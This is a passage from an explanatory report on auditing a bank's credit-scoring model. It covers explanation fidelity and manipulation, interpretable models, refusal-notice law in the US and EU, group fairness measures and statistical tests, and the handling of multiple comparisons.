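*Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models* (Alonso-Robisco and Carbó, 2025) also compares explanations with a known truth. SHAP identified the relevant inputs better than the alternative method, but its explanations could vary a lot with the dataset and the type of model. Good results on another model are therefore weak evidence that SHAP will explain the bank's model accurately.

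Nobody knows which inputs truly determine the loan model's decisions, so its auditor needs a different test. For 500 refusals, the auditor could replace the input that the explanation ranks first with its baseline value and see whether the estimated risk falls. If it falls in 470 cases, the share is 94 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 92 to 96 percent. As a control, the auditor should repeat the test with an input that the explanation ranks low.

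An explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model even when the decision is wrong, because it gives the model's reasons, whether good or bad. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes recent work by three German researchers who conclude that the most popular explanation methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, show people whether the decision about them was wrong.

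Stability is a second property to test. The auditor can change an applicant's income by 1 percent and see whether the main reasons stay the same. If they change, the cause may be the model, since a decision tree's output can jump at a threshold, or the explanation tool, since LIME and some versions of SHAP use random samples. The auditor can separate these causes by rerunning the tool on the unchanged application. If the first-ranked reason changes for 40 of 500 refusals, the letter sent to 8 percent of refused applicants would depend on chance.

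The randomisation check comes from image recognition, where tools highlight the pixels that supposedly led to a classification. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what the classifiers had learned. Some tools, such as Guided Backpropagation, still highlighted nearly the same pixels. They were mostly tracing edges in the picture, which looked convincing because objects have edges. The highlights from simpler tools based on the classifier's gradients did change. The researchers also trained classifiers on shuffled labels, a version of the check that suits the loan model. The auditor shuffles the default records, retrains the model and compares the new explanations with the original ones. If they hardly change, they do not reflect what the model learned about default. A tool can pass this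 check and still be inaccurate.

Finally, the auditor can compare explanation methods. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models for four datasets, including one on German loans, and found that the methods often differed on which inputs mattered most. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had met such disagreements in their own work. Most had no principled way to resolve them, and some preferred the tool they knew best.

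When two explanation tools disagree, it makes sense to test their fidelity on the cases concerned. The disagreement does not prove that either tool is wrong, because tools with different baselines measure different things. Tools that agree may still both be wrong if they share a flaw.

### Explanations that mislead on purpose

SHAP and LIME explain a model's decisions by feeding it altered records, many of which don't resemble any real person. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built models that decided by race or gender alone when a record looked real, and used a harmless input when it looked artificial. LIME named the harmless input as the main reason almost every time. The trick worked less well on SHAP, but still succeeded in many cases.

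Misleading explanations can also persuade people to trust a model. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed in 2020 that an explanation can leave out race and gender and still match the decisions of a model that uses them, because inputs such as postcode carry much of the same information. Participants in their study trusted the model far more after reading such an explanation.

A bank can mislead an auditor without rigging its model by running a sound explanation tool with several baselines and reporting the one that makes postcode look least important. The auditor should therefore choose the method and baseline before seeing any results, and run the tool on the production model without the bank's help. Changing one input in real applications is a useful check because the altered records still look mostly real.

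Honest explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who can only query a hidden model and wants to know whether it uses a certain input. Without explanations, the auditor has to try many pairs of applications that differ only in that input. If the input changes the decision in 1 percent of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95 percent chance of noticing. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, one counterfactual (the nearest case with the opposite decision) is enough, because it differs from the original case in every input the model uses. For a single decision tree, the number of queries can grow with the size of the tree.

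These results assume that the bank answers truthfully. The auditor can submit a counterfactual to confirm that it reverses the decision, but cannot easily confirm that no closer one exists.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead.

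Cynthia Rudin's argument starts from the claim that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, people cannot trust it in the other 10 percent. This is convincing for summaries of a whole model but less so for explanations of a single decision, where a counterfactual can be exactly true and anyone with access to the model can check it.

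Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. She says that when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as income or age, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well after careful work on the data. Her best-known example is a handful of rules, using age, sex and past offences, that predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system used in US courts. The evidence is less clear for credit scoring, where some studies favour boosted trees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that complex models may perform better, but note that Canada's financial supervisor and the Global Risk Institute are less sure.

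When a model is opaque, a typing error in one input can go unnoticed and cause someone to lose their freedom or be refused a loan. But a bank could prevent much of this harm, whatever model it uses, by showing applicants their data.

The argument also assumes that people can understand the interpretable model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that humans can follow only about seven rules at once. A formula with 25 weights is simple in principle, but few loan officers could predict its answers. A model that staff can read is also easier for brokers to game once it leaks.

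Despite these replies, Rudin's conclusion still holds in a conditional form, which is close to what she proposed. A lender should not use a black box if an interpretable model does the job equally well. This applies to the loan bank, whose model did not clearly rank borrowers better than a logistic regression. As a middle way, developers can constrain a complex model during training, for instance so that higher debts never lower the estimated risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite 2025 research in which such constraints improved both credit predictions and interpretability.

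### Explainability in model risk rules

Few supervisors' rules on model risk mention explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from five countries and found that most only imply it, by requiring banks to document a model's logic or have validators judge its soundness. They also note that explainability matters most for the models that lack it, because the rules are strictest for riskier models and opacity makes a model riskier.

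Models bought from other companies are even harder to explain. In a 2024 British survey, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a bought model is unfit for purpose if the bank using it does not fully understand it. Japan's supervisor lets banks validate such models with the best information available.

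The paper recommends that banks use several explanation methods and justify choosing a complex model over a simple one. More controversially, it would let banks use models that fall somewhat short of the standard if they perform "unambiguously and significantly" better. In return, banks would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic shutdown in extreme conditions. When banks use such models to calculate required capital, supervisors could limit them to certain types of loan.

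This trade-off is sensible for risks to the bank, because stability tests and shutdowns can limit its losses even if nobody fully understands the model. But they don't help an applicant who wants to know why the bank said no, and the paper acknowledges that existing guidelines do not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to such customers. Other laws do cover this responsibility, even when the model is accurate.

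### Reasons for refusal under US law

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons lenders give for refusing credit to be specific and to include the principal ones. Telling applicants that they fell short of the bank's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the lender has 30 days to send either the reasons or a notice that the applicant can request them.

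The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, even if their relevance is unclear to the applicant. But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is acceptable. The lender may also compare the applicant with either the average of all applicants or those who only just passed. If most people who just pass are new in their jobs, the first method might give the new job as the main reason and the second might give the debts, and both letters would be lawful.

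The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. The first, from 2022, concerned complex algorithms. In the second, CFPB (2023) told lenders not to tick reasons on its sample form that do not accurately describe their real ones. It withdrew both in May 2025 with 65 other guidance documents, though SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

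The duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The regulation changed in July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns refusal notices. An auditor should therefore take the criteria from the regulation and its commentary rather than the circulars.

The argument now is mostly about enforcement and gaps. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the campaign group Better Markets criticised the OCC's new AI framework for ignoring loan refusals that lack clear reasons. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that a rejected borrower's rights can also depend on how the lender obtained data such as rental history.

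Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, when banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Customers could then spot a wrong debt figure, which a letter that says only "existing debts" might not reveal.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

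European law requires more than a list of factors. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. She asked how the firm had reached that result, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives people in her position a genuine right to an explanation.

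The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

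Companies cannot refuse to explain a decision just by calling the method a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The bank therefore has to keep enough records, including the version of the model it used, to explain a past loan refusal to a judge.

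The case also shows why fidelity matters in law. Dun & Bradstreet had told the woman that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. The Austrian court thought the information she received suggested she was creditworthy, although the company had assessed her as not creditworthy. The Court of Justice held that the company would have to explain such a difference.

An auditor can look for the same fault in the loan bank's letters. Suppose the auditor samples 300 refusals, recalculates the reasons with the production model and the bank's stated method, and finds 12 letters that leave out a principal reason. The estimated error rate is 4 percent, with an interval from about 2 to 7 percent, which corresponds to roughly 300 to 1,000 people a year. With each of these letters, the bank breaches its duty to a particular person, so the auditor should report the fault even if the average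 explanation is excellent and the bank might tolerate the same error rate in a forecast.

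## Testing for bias between groups

Even if every refusal letter is accurate, a model may refuse far more people in one group than in another. No applicant can see this from their own letter, so the auditor has to compare groups.

Whether a statistical difference between groups is unlawful depends on the country, the characteristic and the lender's justification. For example, US law lets a statistically sound scoring system use an applicant's age, provided age does not count against people aged 62 or over. A model that refuses applicants under 30 more often could therefore be statistically biased and still lawful. A loan officer who turns down one woman because she is a woman breaks the law, even though comparing group averages would not reveal it. The auditor should report the difference and the evidence about its causes, and leave the legal conclusion to lawyers.

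### Approval rates, calibration and error rates

Suppose half of the bank's 50,000 applicants are women, and the model approves 18,000 men (72 percent) and 17,000 women (68 percent). The gap is four percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.94. Approval rates are the easiest measure to calculate because they need no repayment data, but they don't show whether the women were riskier borrowers.

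Calibration within groups means that applicants with the same score default equally often, whichever group they belong to. Suppose that 4,000 of the auditor's 10,000 test loans went to women and 6,000 to men, with an average predicted default rate of 4 percent for both. The model predicts 160 defaults among the women and 240 among the men, but 128 women and 272 men defaulted. The predicted total of 400 is correct, yet the model overstates women's risk by a quarter. Chance alone would produce a gap this large for women only about 1 percent of the time. If the model overstates women's risk by the same proportion near the cutoff, the bank refuses women whose true default probability is just above 8 percent.

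Error rates measure how often the model is wrong about people with the same outcome. The false-positive rate is the share the bank refuses among applicants who would have repaid, and the detection rate is the share it refuses among those who would have defaulted. Precision is instead the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.

The bank can estimate these rates only if it approves a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose the sample shows that 16 percent of refused women and 24 percent of refused men default. The bank refuses 8,000 women and 7,000 men a year, so about 6,700 of the women and 5,300 of the men would have repaid. As a share of all good borrowers, including those the bank accepts, this is a false-positive rate of about 29 percent for women and 24 percent for men. These estimates would be rough if the bank approved only 250 women and 250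 men at random.

As with robustness, auditors should report each measure separately. Nguyen and Do gave one neural network an overall fairness score of 0.90 out of 1, although its false-positive rates for men and women differed by 33 percentage points. The test set was small, so the 33-point difference is uncertain.

### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

The best-known threshold for approval rates comes from US hiring guidelines of 1978. Under the version in force in 2024, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). Auditors often apply the rule to other decisions, though it was never a rule about credit.

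The four-fifths rule and a significance test can disagree in both directions:

| | Large sample | Small sample |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in group A | 600 of 1,000 | 12 of 20 |
| Approvals in group B | 500 of 1,000 | 8 of 20 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Four-fifths rule | Pass | Fail |
| p-value | Below 0.0001 | 0.34 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.77 to 0.90 | About 0.35 to 1.27 |

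For the large sample, the auditor can use a two-proportion test. The null hypothesis is that both groups have the same true approval rate, for which the best estimate is 1,100 ÷ 2,000, or 55 percent. The standard error of the difference is then:

√[0.55 × 0.45 × (1 ÷ 1,000 + 1 ÷ 1,000)] = 0.022

The observed difference of 0.10 is about 4.5 standard errors, so chance is a very poor explanation.

With 20 people in each group, Fisher's exact test is safer because it counts the possibilities directly. It fixes the total at 20 approvals among the 40 applicants and assumes that group membership makes no difference. The probability that group A gets exactly k of the approvals is then C(20, k)² ÷ C(40, 20), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as 12 to 8, in either direction, gives 0.34, so a gap at least this large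 would appear about one time in three even without bias.

The four-fifths rule does not account for sample size. If the true approval rate is 70 percent in two groups of 20 applicants, the observed ratio still falls below 0.8 about 26 percent of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* (1979) found that the rule would often flag fair practices and miss a large number of unfair ones. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) also found frequent false alarms in simulations. DCI Consulting's *Adverse Impact Analyses in Bazile V. City of Houston* describes a court dispute over promotions in which the overall process violated the rule, but no significance test found an effect and Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.15.

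Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because even a small gap can be statistically significant in a large sample. If the bank had 25,000 applicants in each group, a gap of one percentage point would be significant, even though the ratio would be 0.99.

Under the guidelines, a ratio above four-fifths can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below it may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not significant. When the sample is too small, agencies may look at a longer period or at the use of the same procedure elsewhere. Courts have not always followed this approach. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, a federal appeals court declined to require practical significance in addition to statistical significance.

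The result of the four-fifths rule also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 95 percent of one group and 80 percent of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.84 and the lender passes, even though it refuses people in the second group four times as often.

An auditor should therefore report the counts, both rates, the difference and the ratio with their confidence intervals, and the number of people affected. For the large sample, the gap is 10 percentage points, with an interval from about 6 to 14, and the true ratio could be below 0.8 even though the observed one is above it. If group B had been approved at group A's rate, 100 more of its members would have received loans. For the small sample, 40 applications are too few to show whether there is bias, so "failed the four-fifths rule" and "no significant bias" would be equally misleading.

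### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute over fairness measures concerns COMPAS, a reoffending score used in US courts. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that satisfies Northpointe's measure cannot also satisfy ProPublica's. In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended.

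The proof takes a few lines. For lending, let p be a group's default rate. Out of N applicants, pN would default, and the bank refuses a share of them equal to the detection rate. If the precision is 0.5, then for every future defaulter it refuses, it also refuses one person who would have repaid. In general, it refuses (1 − precision) ÷ precision good applicants for each defaulter. Dividing by the number of good applicants, (1 − p)N, gives:

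false-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × detection rate

If two groups have the same precision and detection rate but different default rates, only the first factor differs, so their false-positive rates must differ. The exceptions are a model that makes no false refusals (a precision of 1) and one that detects no defaulters.

Suppose a lender knows the outcome for all 10,000 applicants in each of two groups:

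| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 1,000 (10%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Would default, and the lender refuses them | 600 | 1,200 |
| Would repay, but the lender refuses them | 600 | 1,200 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 600 ÷ 9,000 = 6.7% | 1,200 ÷ 8,000 = 15% |

A creditworthy person in group B is more than twice as likely to be turned away. The lender could lower group B's false-positive rate to 6.7 percent, but then its precision or the share of defaulters it detects in that group would have to change. If it still detected 60 percent of defaulters, precision would rise to 69 percent. If precision stayed at 50 percent, it would detect only 27 percent of defaulters.

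Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores, which Chouldechova summarises. They ask for calibration in each group, and also for defaulters to have the same average score in both groups and for good borrowers to have the same average score in both groups. Call these two averages x and y. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its default rate, so for the groups in the table:

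0.1x + 0.9y = 0.1

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0. The model would then have to give every defaulter a probability of 100 percent and everyone else zero, which no real credit model does.

Chouldechova points out that calibration doesn't guarantee equal precision at a particular cutoff. If most refused applicants in one group have scores just above 10 percent and most in another have scores near 30 percent, precision will be higher for the second group, even though every score is accurate.

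These theorems show that the measures cannot all be equal, but that alone does not explain a large gap. If the groups' default rates were 4 and 5 percent, with the same precision and detection rate as before, their false-positive rates would be 2.5 and 3.2 percent. If the auditor finds false-positive rates of 2.5 and 9 percent, the difference in default rates explains very little of the gap.

### Which measure should give way

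Defenders of calibration argue that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. If a 10 percent score meant a true risk of 8 percent for women and 11 percent for men, the bank would hold women to a stricter standard. But a carelessly or even maliciously designed score can still be calibrated. A lender could ignore income and debts and score each applicant by the default rate of their postcode. If both ethnic groups in each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the lender refuses every reliable borrower in a poor area.

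Testing for equal error rates would expose that lender, which is the best argument for the test. People who would have repaid have a strong claim to the same chance of a loan, whatever their group. But false-positive rates also depend on how many people in each group are close to the cutoff, so they can differ even when the model estimates every risk as well as possible.

Equalising error rates between groups usually takes a separate cutoff for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. At every shared cutoff, the group with the higher base rate had more false positives and fewer false negatives, and only separate cutoffs removed the gap. With separate cutoffs, a bank could approve a loan applicant with a 12 percent risk in one group and refuse one with an 11 percent risk in another. US law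 forbids lenders from setting separate cutoffs by sex or ethnicity.

Fewer people defend equal approval rates in lending. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) describes them as unsatisfactory when the groups differ in how often the predicted event occurs. Chouldechova finds them better suited to hiring and university admissions than to predicting crime. One advantage is that they don't rely on recorded outcomes. If the bank's collections staff give some customers extra time to pay and put others straight into default, the default rates are biased, and so is every measure that uses them.

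Many researchers conclude that the choice of criterion depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false-positive rates for detention, and calibration for a medical score that a doctor interprets. By that reasoning, calibration within groups is a sensible pass-or-fail criterion for the loan model, because the bank applies a single cutoff to the estimated probabilities. The report should still include false-positive rates, and if the gap between groups is larger than the default rates explain, the bank should look for a better model.

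### A German procedure for choosing measures

Genovesi, Mönig and colleagues (2023) point out that auditors struggle to reach a consistent final judgement because there are so many fairness indicators and no agreed criteria for each field. They propose minimum requirements for one case, credit checks for small personal loans. In September 2025, DIN published DIN SPEC 91512, a procedure for the financial sector based on the premise that no universal definition of fairness is possible.

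The user has to justify a concept of fairness for the application, choose measures that fit it, and consider whether the effort is proportionate. The procedure also covers when unequal treatment is acceptable and how to evaluate, explain and act on the results.

DIN's *Fairness von KI-Anwendungen im Finanzsektor* (2025), the German text of the standard, recommends using an assurance case, a structured argument that splits a broad claim into narrower ones until each is supported by evidence. The standard applies this method to screening customers against sanctions lists and to credit checks for small loans, and includes a table showing how well various fairness measures suit each use.

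For the loan model, the broad claim might be that the bank does not put women at an unjustified disadvantage. One narrower claim could be that predicted and actual default rates agree for both sexes. The model predicted 160 defaults but only 128 occurred, so this claim fails, and the broad claim fails with it until the bank recalibrates the model. Another narrower claim could be that each input that widens the approval gap also improves the predictions. The auditor can check this by removing inputs one at a time.

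In an assurance case, the bank must explain its choice of measure before anyone sees a result, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering one. But the standard's use cases cover only systems that sort people into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse", not those that produce a score. The loan model does both, so the auditor can follow the procedure for the decision at the 10 percent cutoff but has to add tests of the underlying probabilities. The use cases also leave out measures of fairness between similar individuals, which the standard covers in a separate section. The standard does not describe how to repair a model that fails.

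### Controls for legitimate factors

A gap in approval rates may have an innocent explanation, such as a difference in applicants' debts. In the sample with 600 and 500 approvals, suppose the bank approves 70 percent of applicants with low debts and 20 percent of those with high debts, in both groups. Group A has 800 people with low debts and 200 with high debts, so the bank approves 560 + 40 = 600. Group B has 600 and 400, so it approves 420 + 80 = 500. Among people with similar debts, the approval rates are the same in both groups.

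Chouldechova notes that auditors can calculate all the usual fairness measures within sets of people who share other characteristics. The hard part is deciding which characteristics to control for. Debt is a reasonable control because it directly affects whether someone can repay. But controlling for postcode could hide the bias the auditor is looking for, since postcode may be a stand-in for ethnicity.

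Controlling for too much makes the test meaningless. The loan model always gives the same answer for the same 25 inputs, so if the auditor compares only people with identical inputs, the gap will be zero even if someone designed the model to discriminate through postcodes. Such comparisons make more sense for loan officers, who can treat two identical applications differently. For a model, the auditor should report the gap with and without controls, and justify each control.

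### Testing without recorded ethnicity

Leaving sex and ethnicity out of the loan model does not prevent bias, because other inputs can carry the same information. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) tests for this by measuring how well the inputs predict a person's group. Its measure is the average of the error rates in the two groups, which is 50 percent for random guessing. Suppose a model approves 60 percent of the disadvantaged group. The paper's theorem then sets a limit of 0.5 − 0.6 ÷ 8, or 42.5 percent. If nobody can predict the group from the inputs with an average error that low, no model with that approval rate could violate the four-fifths rule using those inputs. If someone can, a violation is possible, though the actual model may still satisfy the rule.

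To run this test or compare approval rates, the auditor needs to know each applicant's group. US lenders must record ethnicity for most mortgages but generally may not ask about it for other loans, so auditors of those loans estimate it. The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose 60 percent of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 40 percent to group A, so the odds that the applicant belongs to group B are 1.5 to 1. If people in group A are three times as likely as those in group B to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds fall to 0.5 to 1, a probability of 33 percent. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group.

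Estimation errors can make a gap look smaller or larger. Suppose the bank approves 72 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B, the groups are the same size, and the method labels 80 percent of people in each correctly. If the errors are unrelated to approval, each labelled group includes people from both groups, and the measured approval rates are 69.6 and 62.4 percent. The gap appears to be about 7 points instead of 12, and the ratio of the two rates rises from 0.83 to 0.90.

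But the mistakes are usually related to approval, because both the method and the loan model use the applicant's address. People in group B who live in wealthy areas are more likely to be mislabelled as group A and also more likely to get a loan. Suppose the bank approves 70 percent of the mislabelled people in group B and 57.5 percent of the rest. In group A, it approves 60 percent of the mislabelled people and 75 percent of the rest. The true approval rates are still 72 percent for group A and 60 percent for group B, but the labelled groups have rates of 74 and 58 percent, so the gap appears to be 16 points instead of 12.

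The auditor can check the method on the bank's mortgage applicants, whose ethnicity is on record, although they may differ from people who want a $10,000 loan. It also makes sense to count each applicant towards each group in proportion to the estimated probabilities, instead of assigning everyone to their most likely group, and to show how the result changes under different assumptions about the errors.

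### The search for a less discriminatory model

If a model affects groups unequally, the next step is to check whether another model would work as well with a smaller disparity. Under the US hiring guidelines, an employer should look for such alternatives when it validates a selection procedure. If two procedures are "substantially equally valid", it should use the one with the lesser adverse impact.

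Machine learning makes it much easier to search for a model with a smaller gap in approval rates. Developers can train hundreds of versions of the loan model with different inputs and settings, and many will predict about equally well while refusing different people. Suppose the bank's model approves 72 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B, with an AUC of 0.760. A version that doesn't use postcode approves 71 percent of group A and 65 percent of group B, with an AUC of 0.757. The ratio of approval rates rises from 0.83 to 0.92, and for every 10,000 applicants in group B, 500 more get a loan.

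If the correlation between the two AUC estimates is 0.95, the difference of 0.003 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.005 to 0.011. The lack of a significant difference would be a weak reason to call the models equal, since a small test would nearly always find none. It would be better for the bank to decide beforehand how large a loss of AUC it could accept. If the limit is 0.015, the whole interval is within it. The auditor should then repeat the comparison on new data, because some of the advantage of the best of several hundred versions is probably due to luck. The auditor should also check the new version's calibration near the cutoff.

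A search may find a better model, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Requiring a lender to prove that there is no better model is therefore unreasonable, but it is fair to ask what alternatives the lender tried and why it rejected them.

Some lawyers also object that choosing a model by its effect on ethnic groups is itself a decision based on ethnicity. Others reply that the chosen model applies the same formula to everyone and never uses ethnicity as an input. US courts may not find that reply enough, and the federal government has become much less sympathetic to it.

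### US law after April 2026

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a lender intentionally treats people differently, from disparate impact, where a neutral policy harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, among other grounds. For nearly 50 years, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate.

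The CFPB removed that test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The agency argues in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the Act lacks the wording about effects that supports disparate-impact claims under other laws. It acknowledges that congressional reports from the 1970s favoured looking at effects, and that the original regulation relied on those reports. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims in employment and housing but has never ruled on them in credit. The rule follows an April 2025 executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

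Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had already told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

The change matters more for the loan bank than for mortgage lenders, who still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists personal loans among the products the change affects most. The bank also has fewer ways to help a group that its model disadvantages. According to the CFPB's summary of *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

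Two lawsuits challenge the rule. In National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent interpretation by Congress, regulators and courts. Two of the plaintiffs are companies that test lenders' models for bias, so they also have a commercial interest. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. A later article in Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. According to the article, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the agency. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other suit on 29 October.

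The legal standing of the four-fifths rule is also in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the 1978 guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional, and OPM, the US government's personnel agency, then removed references to them from its regulations. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November. Auditors can still calculate the ratio, which New York City's law on hiring audits relies on, but they should no longer present 0.8 as a threshold that federal agencies endorse.

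A US bank still has reasons to test for bias. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including through a proxy chosen for that purpose, and a test result may be the first sign of it. Applicants generally have five years to sue under the Act, so if the courts restore the effects test, a bank might have to defend decisions it makes today.

### State and European requirements

State laws did not change with the federal rule, and some are getting stricter. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact regulation in December 2025. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, describes it mainly through the complaint of the trade group suing to block it. According to the complaint, someone challenging a lender may rely on national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the gap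 between groups is large or statistically significant. Housing providers and home lenders must also prove that no less discriminatory way to achieve their goal was available.

The association argues that the safest way to comply would be to consider race, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on this when the suit was filed in September. The association's objection to census figures has some merit, because a lender's applicants can differ a lot from the local population. But a lender that discourages one group from applying would look fair if the auditor studied only its applicants, so an audit for a New Jersey lender should probably use both applicant data and census figures.

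In the EU, by contrast, directives prohibit indirect discrimination by ethnicity and sex in the supply of services, including credit, unless the lender has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. A neutral rule with unequal effects can therefore be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. For the loan model, the auditor would need evidence that postcode improves the predictions and that the bank could not achieve the same accuracy with a less harmful input. From December 2027, the AI Act's duty to examine credit-scoring data for bias will also apply, but the Act does not specify a fairness measure or an acceptable gap.

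National laws set the detailed rules, which do not always favour the applicant. HIIG's *Praxisbericht Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (2025), from a German internet research institute, recommends extending Germany's equal-treatment act to consumer lending and reversing the burden of proof. The lender would then have to show that it had not discriminated, instead of the burden falling on a rejected applicant, who can rarely see anyone else's data.

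## From test results to an audit opinion

Tests in all six categories could easily give the loan bank's auditor 100 results, and chance alone will make some of them look bad. If the model is faultless, each test has a 95 percent chance of raising no alarm at the 5 percent level. If the tests are also independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

On average there would be five false alarms. Many audit tests reuse the same loans, so false alarms may come in clusters, but this doesn't change the average.

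### Correcting for many tests

The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, as in the robustness tests on slices of borrowers. For 100 tests, this Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0005, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent or less.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank × 0.05 ÷ 100. Suppose these are the five smallest, and the other 95 are well above their thresholds:

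| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.0030 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.0098 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |

The auditor finds the last row whose p-value is within the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, which here is the third, and flags that row and every row above it. Bonferroni would flag only the first. Benjamini-Hochberg allows some false alarms but limits their average share of the flagged results to 5 percent, provided the tests are independent or positively related. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses this method to decide which of many subgroups to flag.

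Both corrections can cause an audit to miss real faults. The fifth p-value is for the finding that the loan model predicted 160 defaults among women when only 128 occurred. If the model does overstate women's risk by a quarter, an uncorrected test on those 4,000 loans has about a 75 percent chance of detecting it. The Bonferroni correction lowers that chance to about 15 percent.

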